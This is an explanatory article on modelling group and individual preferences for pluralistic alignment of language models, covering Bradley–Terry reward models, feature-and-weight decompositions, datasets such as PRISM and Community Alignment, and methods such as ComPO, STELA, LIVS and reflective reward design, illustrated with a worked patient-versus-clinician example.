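# Modelling group preferences for pluralistic alignment from elicited attributes and from latent features

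## What a group preference model is

A group preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several responses from an AI system the members of a group will prefer. The group may be a country, a profession, an online community, or a set of people whom an algorithm has grouped together because they make similar choices. Developers want these predictions because they train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on human judgments of the output, and those judgments differ. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that some people who ask about a technical concept want a concise definition while others want a long explanation with examples, and that a medical professional needs different health information from a patient trying to understand a diagnosis. The preferences in these cases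 differ because people have different needs, not because they disagree about quality.

Model builders can learn about such differences by asking people who they are and what they judge by, or by collecting their choices between responses and using an algorithm to infer how those people differ. Both kinds of evidence go into the same mathematical form, which starts from a single choice between two responses.

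### From choices to a score

A pairwise comparison is a record that a person preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model condenses many such records into a function r(x, y), which assigns a number to response y given prompt x. A higher number means that people are likelier to prefer the response. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

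P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. If the rewards are equal, the probability of picking the first response is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the first response's reward is one point higher, and to 0.88 if it is two points higher. The formula allows for inconsistent choices, so a person whose reward for the first response is one point higher will still pick the second about 27 times in 100.

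To fit a reward model, a developer computes the probability that the current model gives to the choice the person made in each recorded comparison. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a choice given a probability of 0.88 has a loss of 0.13, and one given 0.12 has a loss of 2.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce responses with high reward, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

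The standard form of this procedure discards the identity of the person who made each choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that the model therefore fits the average of everyone's probabilities, as if there were one user whose preferences matched the population mean. They illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer the first response and 49% the second. The Bradley–Terry rewards that fit this split differ by only 0.04, but a chatbot tuned to maximise reward gives the first response every time, so 49% of users always get the answer they like less. If the chatbot instead sampled the two responses in proportion to their popularity, everyone would get the answer they like less about half the time.

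Barreto and colleagues also describe the problem as a game. A player who must choose a response before learning who the user is can satisfy at most 51% of users, while one who learns the user's identity first can satisfy all of them, provided each user's preference is firm and the player knows it. The same analysis shows that this advantage disappears when all users want the same thing, and that a model which tells users apart will then generally need more training data to reach the same accuracy.

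A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices can distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, because unanimous choices produce a wide gap in reward and an even split produces none. Gârbacea also writes that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish these cases, which is too strong if taken literally. However, the pooled model gives the same probability, 0.5, when two firm camps split evenly and when the whole population is indifferent. The chatbot's choice of response matters to everybody in the first case but makes no difference in the second.

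Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to fit an AI system to people whose preferences differ, without averaging the differences away. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton pluralistic system covers the reasonable views, which here are to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A steerable pluralistic system faithfully follows a stated perspective, for instance that access for people with limited mobility comes first. A distributionally pluralistic system gives answers in proportion to the population's views, so if 50% of people hold the first view, 30% the second and 20% the third, it gives the three answers at those rates. A group preference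 model is most relevant to the second and third aims, because following a group's perspective or matching its distribution of views requires an estimate of what its members prefer.

### Features and weights

The simplest way to let rewards differ between people is to split the reward into a part that describes the response and a part that describes whoever is judging it:

r(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, the features of the response, and w is a list of the same length, the weights that a person or group puts on those features. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Barreto and colleagues use this form, as does *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026). Everyone shares the same φ, so all disagreement is represented as differences in w.

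Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ((φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))·w) as the probability that the person prefers y to y′. This matters for data collection because if two responses have the same value on a feature, that feature cancels out, and the choice between them carries no information about how much the person cares about it.

Because this form adds up features, it cannot capture that someone likes detail only when the language is plain, unless one of the features represents that combination. It also gives each person a fixed w. Gârbacea stresses that the same user may want different responses when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. The model can account for this difference only if φ reflects the situation, and φ can reflect only what the prompt reveals about it.

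In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot about the side effects of a blood-pressure drug. Response A explains them in plain language without figures. Response B gives incidence rates and mechanisms in clinical terms. The two features are plain language and detail, so A has features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1). The average weights on these features are (2, 0) for patients and (0, 2) for clinicians. Ana is a patient, but she has lived with her condition for years and reads the trial reports, so her weights are (0.5, 1.5).

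| Who judges | Weights (plain language, detail) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on average | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Clinicians on average | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Ana | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |

Suppose that patients and clinicians use the chatbot in equal numbers and that every user has exactly the average weights of their group. The share preferring A is then 0.5, and a pooled reward model gives A and B the same reward. A system that knows which group a user belongs to can serve A to patients and B to clinicians, and each user then gets the preferred response 88% of the time instead of 50%. (A response that was both plain and detailed, with features (1, 1), would score 2 for both groups and remove the conflict. The example assumes that nobody has written one.)

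The group model selects A for Ana because she is a patient, but she prefers B nearly three times out of four, so choosing at random would match her preference more often.

### Two senses of "attribute"

The literature uses "attribute" for two different things, so a developer who models groups by their attributes has to say which is meant. Sorensen and colleagues describe steering a model towards attributes, such as groups of people from a shared culture, schools of political or philosophical thought, and particular values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people to rate attributes of a chatbot's responses, such as factuality, fluency and creativity.

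A descriptor is an attribute of a person or group, such as age, country, community, role or stated values. A criterion is a named attribute of a response that people say they judge by, such as plain language or detail. Both are elicited attributes, because the developer obtains them by asking. A criterion is a candidate for an entry of φ, while a descriptor can only serve as a clue to w because it describes a person or group rather than a response. For example, Ana's role as a patient is a descriptor, and the averages above suggest weights of (2, 0) for patients. Her statement that she judges medical answers by their detail is about criteria, and it suggests weights close to her actual ones.

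The developer can obtain either part of the formula by asking people or by learning from their choices. To build φ by asking, the developer has people name their criteria, then has raters or a language model score every response on each one. To learn φ, the developer fits it to comparisons. In the version that Eldagla and colleagues describe, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and training finds a small number of directions in that space, such as eight, that together predict people's choices. The resulting entries of φ are latent features, which are dimensions of responses that all users share. Barreto and colleagues say each entry can be interpreted as a criterion people use, but training doesn't label the entries. A developer can also add handmade features for safety or factuality to a learned φ, which Barreto and colleagues count as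 an advantage of the linear form.

The weights can also be either elicited or inferred. Ana can say how important plain language and detail are to her, or she can say that she is a patient and receive the patients' average. Alternatively, she can compare some pairs of responses, and the developer can keep φ fixed and find the weights that make her choices most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it does not require Ana to explain her choices.

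When φ is learned, its features have no names, so people can't rate their importance, and their stated priorities can't be used directly to set w. A descriptor such as "patient" can still be used, because a developer can average the weights of all patients on unnamed features as easily as on named ones. Methods that learn both φ and w from comparisons and keep the number of features small are low-rank models.

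### A group and its members

The same formula covers groups and individuals, so the two are easy to confuse. Eldagla and colleagues separate them by writing each person's weights as the sum of a term shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. A term for a group within the population can be added to this sum. If patients and clinicians are equally numerous, the population average in the example is (1, 1). Patients as a group deviate from it by (1, −1), and Ana deviates from the patients by (−1.5, 1.5). The three terms add up to her weights, (0.5, 1.5). A group model estimates the first two terms and leaves out the third, so how well it serves Ana depends on the size of her personal deviation, which may be tiny for many other patients.

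"What the group prefers" can also mean more than one thing. Suppose the only patients are Ana and Ben, and Ben's weights are (3.5, −1.5), so he wants plain language and dislikes detail. Their average weights are (2, 0), the same as the patients' average in the table, and for those weights the formula gives a probability of 0.88 of preferring A. But Ana prefers A with probability 0.27 and Ben with probability 0.99, and the mean of the two is 0.63. The results differ because the logistic function is nonlinear, so averaging the weights is not equivalent to averaging the choice probabilities. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons of these two patients would approach 0.63, which is the right figure if the goal is to match the share of the group's choices that favor A. The 0.88 describes a typical patient, meaning one whose weights equal the average, but neither Ana nor Ben has those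 weights.

Errors can also cancel between groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A, but the model predicts 20% and 80%. The model gets the overall share right, at 50%, while being badly wrong about both groups. Wu and Bodhwani offer the example only to show that this can happen. A claim to represent people's preferences therefore has to name the people it covers, whether a whole population, a country or a subgroup, and be checked at that level. Using finer groups also makes estimation harder, since each further division by age, gender or religion leaves fewer respondents from whom to estimate the weights.

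Researchers disagree on whether fitting a single person counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation under steerable pluralism because the developer steers the model to a particular user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem. They would say that predicting Ana correctly does not show that a system represents the disagreement among patients, and that a system that perfectly matches the share of patients who hold each view may still give Ana the wrong answer. Separating the two problems is more useful for judging evidence, because claims about fitting a person and claims about representing a group need different tests, even when one model is meant to do both.

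### PRISM and Community Alignment

Much of the evidence on real people comes from two public datasets that link choices to information about the chooser.

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations with chatbots, writing their own prompts. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and covers 21 language models. The instructions asked for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to the participant or reflecting their values, and two about something on which people in their community or country would disagree. In the first turn, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".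 The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two replies per turn.

PRISM therefore contains ratings rather than direct choices between pairs. Researchers who want comparisons have to derive them by treating the higher-rated of two replies as the preferred one. This discards information about how strongly the person felt, but it avoids assuming that one person's 70 means the same as another's.

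The survey recorded both kinds of elicited attribute. The descriptors are age, gender, employment status, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence, plus a short description participants wrote of their own values. For the criteria, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it is that a language model is, for example, factual, fluent, creative or safe. They largely agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, whose mean ratings lay between 86 and 89. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had a mean rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. After each conversation, participants rated the same criteria again, this time as reasons for choosing the model they scored highest. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation,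 the models on offer or the design of the task may be responsible, so the weak correlation alone does not show that people misreport what they care about.

Community Alignment is a larger and newer dataset. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They collected 233,319 comparisons in two waves during 2025, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators saw four responses and picked the one they preferred, with instructions to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. Each pick counts as one comparison in the total, although it yields three pairs because the chosen response can be paired with each of the others. The descriptors are country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. The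 closest thing to criteria is the written explanations that annotators gave for 44% of their choices.

Zhang and colleagues designed the dataset to avoid the cancelling of features described above. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if all the candidate replies are secular, we can't tell from their choices who prefers which. Zhang and colleagues therefore instructed a language model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values, instead of drawing each one independently.

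The datasets also differ in how much data they have per person and per prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, so individual weights are easier to estimate in Community Alignment. In PRISM each prompt has a single rater, so a difference between two people's choices may come from the people or from the questions they asked. In Community Alignment at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement on those prompts is directly visible. However, Community Alignment's prepared prompts deliberately left out politics and physical health, while PRISM was designed to include controversial topics.

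Neither sample is representative of the world's population. PRISM skews White, Western and educated. Community Alignment required all annotators to know some English, and 69% of its Indian annotators are men, though Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Their paper also reports a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people, and Eldagla and colleagues mistakenly give that number as the size of Community Alignment. The descriptors in both datasets are mostly standard demographic ones, and neither dataset includes a role such as patient or clinician, which is the only descriptor that matters in Ana's example.

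## The case for building models from elicited attributes

Developers who build preference models from elicited attributes start with groups whose members know they belong. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a community as people whose demographic, economic, cultural, political or emotional ties give them a strong sense of collective identity. Such people can object when a model gets them wrong. For example, a patient who learns that a chatbot assumes patients don't want figures can dispute this on behalf of other patients. Members of a cluster found by an algorithm would find this harder, because they may not know the cluster exists.

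With named criteria, users can also dispute the reasons for a model's choice. If a chatbot picks a response because it scored high on plain language, a user can check whether the response is plain and argue about how much plainness should count.

Elicited attributes also have a practical advantage for new users. A developer can infer Ana's weights only after she has made some comparisons, but has her descriptor as soon as she fills in a form. Predicting the preferences of someone who has made few or no comparisons is known as the cold-start problem.

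Finally, a declared group can be audited, because the developer knows who is in it. Wu and Bodhwani consider this the most defensible use of descriptors, and they warn against assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint. Their audit compares the chatbot's behaviour with and without the group label:

gain = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

P_H is the distribution of answers that members of the group give, P₀ is the chatbot's distribution when nobody mentions the group, P_g is its distribution when someone does, and D measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose that 88% of patients prefer response A, and that the chatbot gives A half the time by default and 95% of the time when told that the user is a patient. The distance falls from 38 percentage points to 7, a gain of 31. If the label instead made the chatbot give A 5% of the time, its behaviour would change just as much, but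 the distance would grow to 83 points and the gain would be −45. A large change in a chatbot's answers in response to a label may therefore reflect a stereotype.

### Predicting weights from descriptors

The simplest design writes a person's descriptors as a list of numbers, a, and predicts the person's weights from it:

w = Γa

Γ is a table with one row for each feature of a response and one column for each descriptor. Multiplying Γ by *a* adds up the columns that apply to the person. In the blood-pressure example, *a* has two entries. The first equals 1 for patients and the second equals 1 for clinicians. The columns of Γ are the average weights of the two groups, (2, 0) and (0, 2).

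The developer estimates Γ by substituting Γa for w in the Bradley–Terry formula and fitting the formula to the choices of people whose descriptors are known. With 6 features and 22 descriptors, Γ has 132 entries to estimate, regardless of how many people use the chatbot.

For Ana, a is (1, 0), so the model predicts that she prefers the plain response with probability 0.88, the same as for patients generally. Her true probability is 0.27. The model's average loss, as defined in the previous section, is 1.59 on her choices between these two responses, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 0.5. More data from other patients would not improve the predictions for her, because it only makes the estimate of the patient column more precise.

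Another descriptor might help. Suppose that the few patients who have lived with a condition for years differ from the rest by (−1.5, 1.5). A developer who asks how long people have had their condition can add a column with those values, and the model then correctly predicts (0.5, 1.5) for Ana. But the developer has to think of the question, and the answer has to correlate with a real difference in preferences. Only measurements on real people can show how often it does.

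### Conditioning on a community's name

A language model can also take a descriptor as text, without converting it to numbers first. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with communities on Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. Members choose which subreddits to join, and subreddits on the same subject can have different standards. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule.

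Kumar and colleagues collected over a million preference pairs from 187 subreddits. Each pair is two comments replying to the same question. They treated a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other but received at least twice as many upvotes, because earlier comments usually collect more votes by being visible for longer. They trained two reward models, one of which was given the subreddit's name before the question.

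They also tuned a chatbot on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained one version with subreddit names and another without. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. They also gave the version trained with names the name of a random subreddit from the same domain, and compared its answers with those it gave under the right name.

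| Domain (number of subreddits) | Reward model accuracy without name | Reward model accuracy with name | Chatbot trained with names beats chatbot trained without | Random name beats right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (11) | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science (71) | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History (5) | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics (63) | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
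| Gender and sexuality (37) | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Including the subreddit's name improves the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, partly because a question often reveals which subreddit it came from, and then the name adds little. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question, and found that the chatbot's advantage shrank as the classifier became more confident in the correct subreddit. The name has a larger effect on generated answers, and the results with random names show that the chatbot uses the content of the label. However, GPT-4 was also given the subreddit's name when it judged the answers, so its verdicts partly measure how well an answer matches GPT-4's own representation of the community.

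A smaller test with people gave a similar result. Annotators made 717 judgments, covering about 30 questions for each of eight subreddits. They preferred the chatbot trained with subreddit names 46.5% of the time and the other 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%, and results for history were mixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models lean liberal and male by default, so the names help communities that differ from that default. The annotators stood in for the communities, but only 58% were at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged, and they agreed with each other only modestly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

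Reddit publishes vote totals but not individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to assume that each community has a single preference. The totals don't show the preferences of a member like Ana, who disagrees with most of her group. The experiment can show that a label helps predict what a community rewards, but not how many of its members the prediction fits.

### Learning a new group from a few answers

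A community's name is of little use if the group is missing from the language model's training data. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) addresses this by training a small neural network to learn a new group's preferences from examples. Each example pairs a survey question and a possible answer, which a language model turns into a list of numbers x, with the share y of the group that chose that answer.

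Training repeats the same exercise many times. The algorithm picks one of the training groups at random and splits its n examples into m that the network may see in full and n − m whose shares are hidden. The network predicts the hidden shares, and training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_m), summed over i from m + 1 to n.

The network thus learns to predict a group's opinions from a few known ones. For a new group, the developer supplies some of its answers without retraining θ.

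Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 demographic groups in the United States, using 500 survey questions, and on 14 countries, using 2,554 questions. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with 15 or 20 examples for each new group depending on the language model. The score measured how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one. Averaged over these settings, the method scored 7.1% higher than the best alternative on the American groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. It also did better than prompts that told a language model which group to imitate, so a few real answers were more useful for prediction than the group's label alone.

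The network needs only a few of these examples, but each one is a percentage breakdown of answers from everyone surveyed in the group. In one test, the network learned about Nigeria from fewer than ten examples, but somebody first had to survey enough Nigerians to produce them. The surveys are also multiple-choice, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on longer responses.

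They also ran the method on individuals, using 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys. The network predicted 18 of each person's answers from 12 others. It was more accurate on average than a language model prompted with the person's demographic details, such as income, religion and age. For someone like Ana, a dozen of her own answers are likely to predict her other answers better than her demographic details would.

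### Crossed descriptors and empty cells

Asking for more descriptors can also fail, for statistical reasons. The formula w = Γa adds up separate effects, so it assumes that being over 65 shifts a person's weights by the same amount in Brazil as in France. If that is false, the developer has to give each combination of descriptors its own column, and the number of combinations multiplies with each descriptor added.

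Suppose a developer sorts the 3,603 annotators of Community Alignment by 5 countries, 2 genders, 4 age bands, 3 levels of education and 3 political leanings. Modelling a separate effect for each category takes 17 columns. Crossing the descriptors produces 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 360 cells, with an average of ten people in each. Adding 5 categories of ethnicity makes 1,800 cells, with an average of two. If every annotator were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 240 cells would be empty. The number would probably be higher in practice, because real populations are spread much less evenly.

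Even the cells that have people in them give noisy estimates. If individual members' weights vary around their cell's average with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two cells' averages has a standard error of 0.67 with ten people in each cell and 1.5 with two. Patients and clinicians in the example differ by 2 on each feature, which is enough to reverse which response they prefer. With two people per cell, the standard error is three quarters of that difference. This calculation also assumes that the developer knows each person's weights exactly, which a few dozen comparisons cannot guarantee.

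Noise can be mistaken for a finding about a group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each cell, comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions, and testing the model on combinations left out of training. Developers can also use partial pooling, which moves the estimates for small cells towards those for similar people. Wu and Bodhwani add that questions on which groups agree are as informative as those on which they differ, because a model that predicts disagreement where there is none is producing stereotypes.

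Using one descriptor at a time avoids small cells, but a person can then belong to several groups, each with its own set of predictions. The American groups in Zhao and colleagues' test include Hindus and college graduates, for example, and the method has no rule for combining the two sets of predictions for a Hindu college graduate.

### Asking communities for their criteria

The designs described so far involve asking people who they are. Bergman and colleagues instead asked people what they objected to in a chatbot's responses and why. They held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

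The process had four stages. First, experts on online abuse listed themes of toxic speech against each group, and the researchers used a language model to generate conversations on those themes, keeping the ambiguous ones. Next, participants rated each conversation for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, discussed it for part of a 90-minute session, and rated it again. Two of the researchers then turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, the comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Finally, outside experts compared the rules with the original comments.

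Bergman and colleagues sorted the resulting 38 rules into ten categories and compared them with rules that developers had written for three chatbots. Anthropic had 57 rules for Claude, DeepMind had 23 for Sparrow and Meta had 11 for Llama 2. The shares below cover five of the categories, and a rule can count in more than one.

| Category of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
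| Avoid causing harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Be impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Be helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Be humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Be factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

The participants' discussions also clarified what the categories meant. "Humble" covers complaints that the chatbot made assumptions about the user. In one conversation, a student from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot said the student was no longer underprivileged because they had worked for five years. Participants would have preferred it to say it could not tell and refer the student to someone who could.

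The comparison with developers is more convincing than the comparison between communities. Impartiality accounts for five of the 21 rule categories for the Latina/o/x groups (23.8%) and three of 21 for the women's groups (14.3%), a difference of only two categories. Participants also responded to conversations that the researchers had chosen, so a topic such as human rights may be missing from their rules because it was missing from the conversations.

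Focus groups produce criteria but no weights, and 44 people cannot represent four large populations. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a way to consult more people. A representative sample of the American public submitted more than 1,000 statements about good and bad outcomes of chatbot conversations on sensitive subjects such as mental health. The statements also covered the values that should constrain the chatbot. Participants voted on statements, a model predicted the votes they had not cast, and the researchers totalled real and predicted votes by age, religion, political party and other descriptors. These totals show which groups support a criterion, although they are partly predictions. In health care, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) combines data collected from communities with the views of domain experts to set the categories for evaluating chatbots. A developer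 would need something close to this for the patients in the running example.

### From 634 concepts to one label

The Local Intersectional Visual Spaces (*LIVS*) dataset goes beyond criteria to judgments. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal to adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to local views of what makes a public space inclusive. The data are about pictures of streets and parks, but the steps would be the same for text.

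In six workshops, 28 participants compared images of existing places and described their reactions, which produced 634 concepts such as lighting, seating and multilingual signs. The researchers merged these into 35 criteria. Participants in a validation workshop and 34 interviews then ranked and refined them into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

Eighteen participants then compared pairs of generated images by moving a slider for each criterion from −1 (strongly prefer the left image) to +1 (strongly prefer the right). Pilot participants had found six criteria at once too difficult, so each comparison showed three, chosen at random. The full dataset has 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images.

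This amounts to φ and its scores in the participants' own terms. A developer could fit a separate score for each criterion and let each group set its own weights. Mushkani and colleagues instead trained the generator with DPO, which accepts only one preferred image per pair, so they took a majority vote across each annotator's criteria. If an annotator preferred the left image on two criteria and the right image on the third, the left image won.

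The vote discards the strength of each preference. Suppose an annotator moves the slider slightly left for comfort (−0.1) and invitingness (−0.1) but far right for accessibility (+0.9). The average favours the right image by 0.23, but the vote favours the left because two of the three scores do. For someone who uses a wheelchair, accessibility could determine whether the place is usable at all.

The label also depends on which criteria happen to appear. Suppose an annotator prefers the left image on four of the six criteria and the right image on two. Of the 20 possible sets of three criteria, 4 include both of the criteria that favour the right image, so the label will be "right" 20% of the time. If the annotator's preferences are split three to three, "left" and "right" are equally likely. In both cases the procedure produces contradictory training data even though the annotator hasn't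 changed their mind.

Participants later compared images from the tuned and original generators. They preferred the tuned one in 700 cases and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. (The paper gives the total as 2,200, but the counts add up to 2,100, the figure in Mushkani (2026), *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis by the dataset's lead author.) Participants therefore chose the tuned generator in 70% of the cases where they had a preference, but they had none in just over half of all cases. The gains were larger for comfort and invitingness, which had more training judgments, and neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity.

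Mushkani and colleagues offer several explanations for the neutral answers, including balanced preferences and differences too subtle to see. Majority voting could also have contributed by blurring what the generator learned about each criterion. The thesis argues that a city should treat this indeterminate area as a matter for governance rather than force it into optimisation.

The ratings of two participants complicate the idea that the criteria belong to the community. These two joined after the workshops that set the criteria, and they rated the two generators about equally, while most others favoured the tuned one. A sample of two is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if the workshops had taught participants to see places in terms of the six criteria.

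### Asking one person at a time

Criteria can also come from a single person, which avoids treating Ana as a typical patient. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a system that uses a conversation with a language model to learn what someone means by a value such as "respectful". An earlier, longer version, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), explains the steps with a small simulated world. Four agents each own an orchard on a 6 × 6 grid, and one of them moves around picking apples.

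The system sorts over 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the user a typical recording from each. The user writes one to three sentences on whether the agent was respectful and why. The language model then generates criteria the user may be applying, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. The user can accept, reject or revise these criteria and reassess the recordings until the definition of respectful behaviour stops changing.

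The language model then uses the whole conversation to assign each new recording a probability of being respectful and a probability of being disrespectful. The uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the two, so it is 0.9 when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The user explains their judgement of the most uncertain recording, and the process repeats until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. The language model, together with the conversation, then serves as that person's reward model.

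Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behaviour, and nine others used it for moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Its predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a language model that had not led the user through the reflection. Participants differed widely in what they meant by the values. The paper also proposes a use for groups. A developer who has a reward model for each person can choose openly how to combine them, for example by favouring the worst-off member, whereas with ordinary pooling that choice is made by default. However, thirty people's judgements of toy scenarios are weak evidence about chatbot responses, and each new user has to complete the dialogue.

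Users who already know their criteria can skip the conversation. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called few-shot comparative regression, in which the user or developer sets a target between 0 and 1 for each named attribute. For each attribute, a language model receives a definition and five similar scored examples, then scores all the candidate responses together, writing a reason before each score. The system picks the response whose scores are closest to the targets in Euclidean distance.

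Suppose Ana sets her target at 0.3 for plain language and 0.9 for detail. The plain response, at (1, 0), is 1.14 away and the clinical one, at (0, 1), is 0.32 away, so she gets the clinical one. She would still get it if there were a response that was both plain and detailed, at (1, 1), because that response would be 0.71 away. Under her weights of (0.5, 1.5), however, it would have the highest reward of the three, because more of an attribute always raises the reward when its weight is positive. Targets suit attributes such as length, where people can have too much, but a model that uses them can reject a response merely for being plainer than the user asked.

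Adams and colleagues built two tests from existing data. One has 336 scenarios scored on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority, at seven levels each, which allows 7⁶ = 117,649 targets. The other has 500 prompts scored on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, at five levels each, which allows 3,125 targets. Once the language model has scored the responses, the system can serve any of these targets without rescoring them. Adams and colleagues report that their method followed targets with several attributes more accurately than a prompt that stated the target in words. But they generated the targets by combining levels, so the tests measure whether a system can follow a profile, not whether a person's stated profile predicts their choices.

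### When people cannot state their criteria

That gap underlies a common objection to elicitation. Kumar and colleagues argue that preferences are often implicit, and that putting them into words or splitting them into interpretable dimensions may be impractical. Reddit users, for example, rarely explain their votes. The weak correlation in PRISM between people's stated criteria and their later reasons is consistent with this. The Montreal annotators had a related difficulty. Their project had named inclusivity as a criterion, but they often could not say which of two images was more inclusive.

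Defenders of elicitation can partly answer this objection with descriptors, since Ana can say that she is a patient without knowing why she prefers one response to another. When developers need criteria, they usually ask people to react to examples. Both the STELA focus groups and the apple-farming system work this way, and people who could not have defined "respectful" in advance could still say what was wrong with a particular case.

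*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* goes further and argues that people do not always have a finished preference to report. It draws on psychological research which holds that people facing an unfamiliar question construct their preferences as they think about it. On that view, a quick choice between two responses is no more accurate than a considered statement, and may be less so. If Ana picks the plain response in a hurry but decides after some discussion that she wants the incidence rates, her second judgment has a better claim to guide a medical chatbot.

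A conversation can change a preference as well as clarify it. In the apple-farming example, the language model brings up garbage collection, and a user who had never thought of it may adopt it as a consideration out of politeness. The gain in accuracy shows that the dialogue helps a model predict a participant's judgments, but not whether the participant would have judged the same way without it. Developers therefore have to decide which judgment to predict. People's immediate choices are probably good enough for everyday matters such as whether an answer should be short or long, but the case for reflection is stronger when the stakes are high and the question is new to the user.

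### Who chooses the criteria

A second objection is that elicitation only appears to give the community control. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, argue that most datasets for training and evaluating language models rely on criteria such as helpfulness or toxicity that researchers picked in advance, often with a Western outlook. They extend the criticism to participatory projects, noting that participants in STELA judged samples that researchers had curated on preset themes. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues had tried to limit this by asking participants in each community's first session which themes were missing and adding those to the second session.

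Soni and colleagues address this problem by letting participants devise criteria from scratch. They ran a pilot with two groups, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and professionals from India, whose task was to derive criteria for a chatbot that teaches history. Participants practised on an unrelated subject so that the examples would not suggest any answers. They talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked, labelled its responses in their own words, grouped the labels, and then met to agree on the most important criteria.

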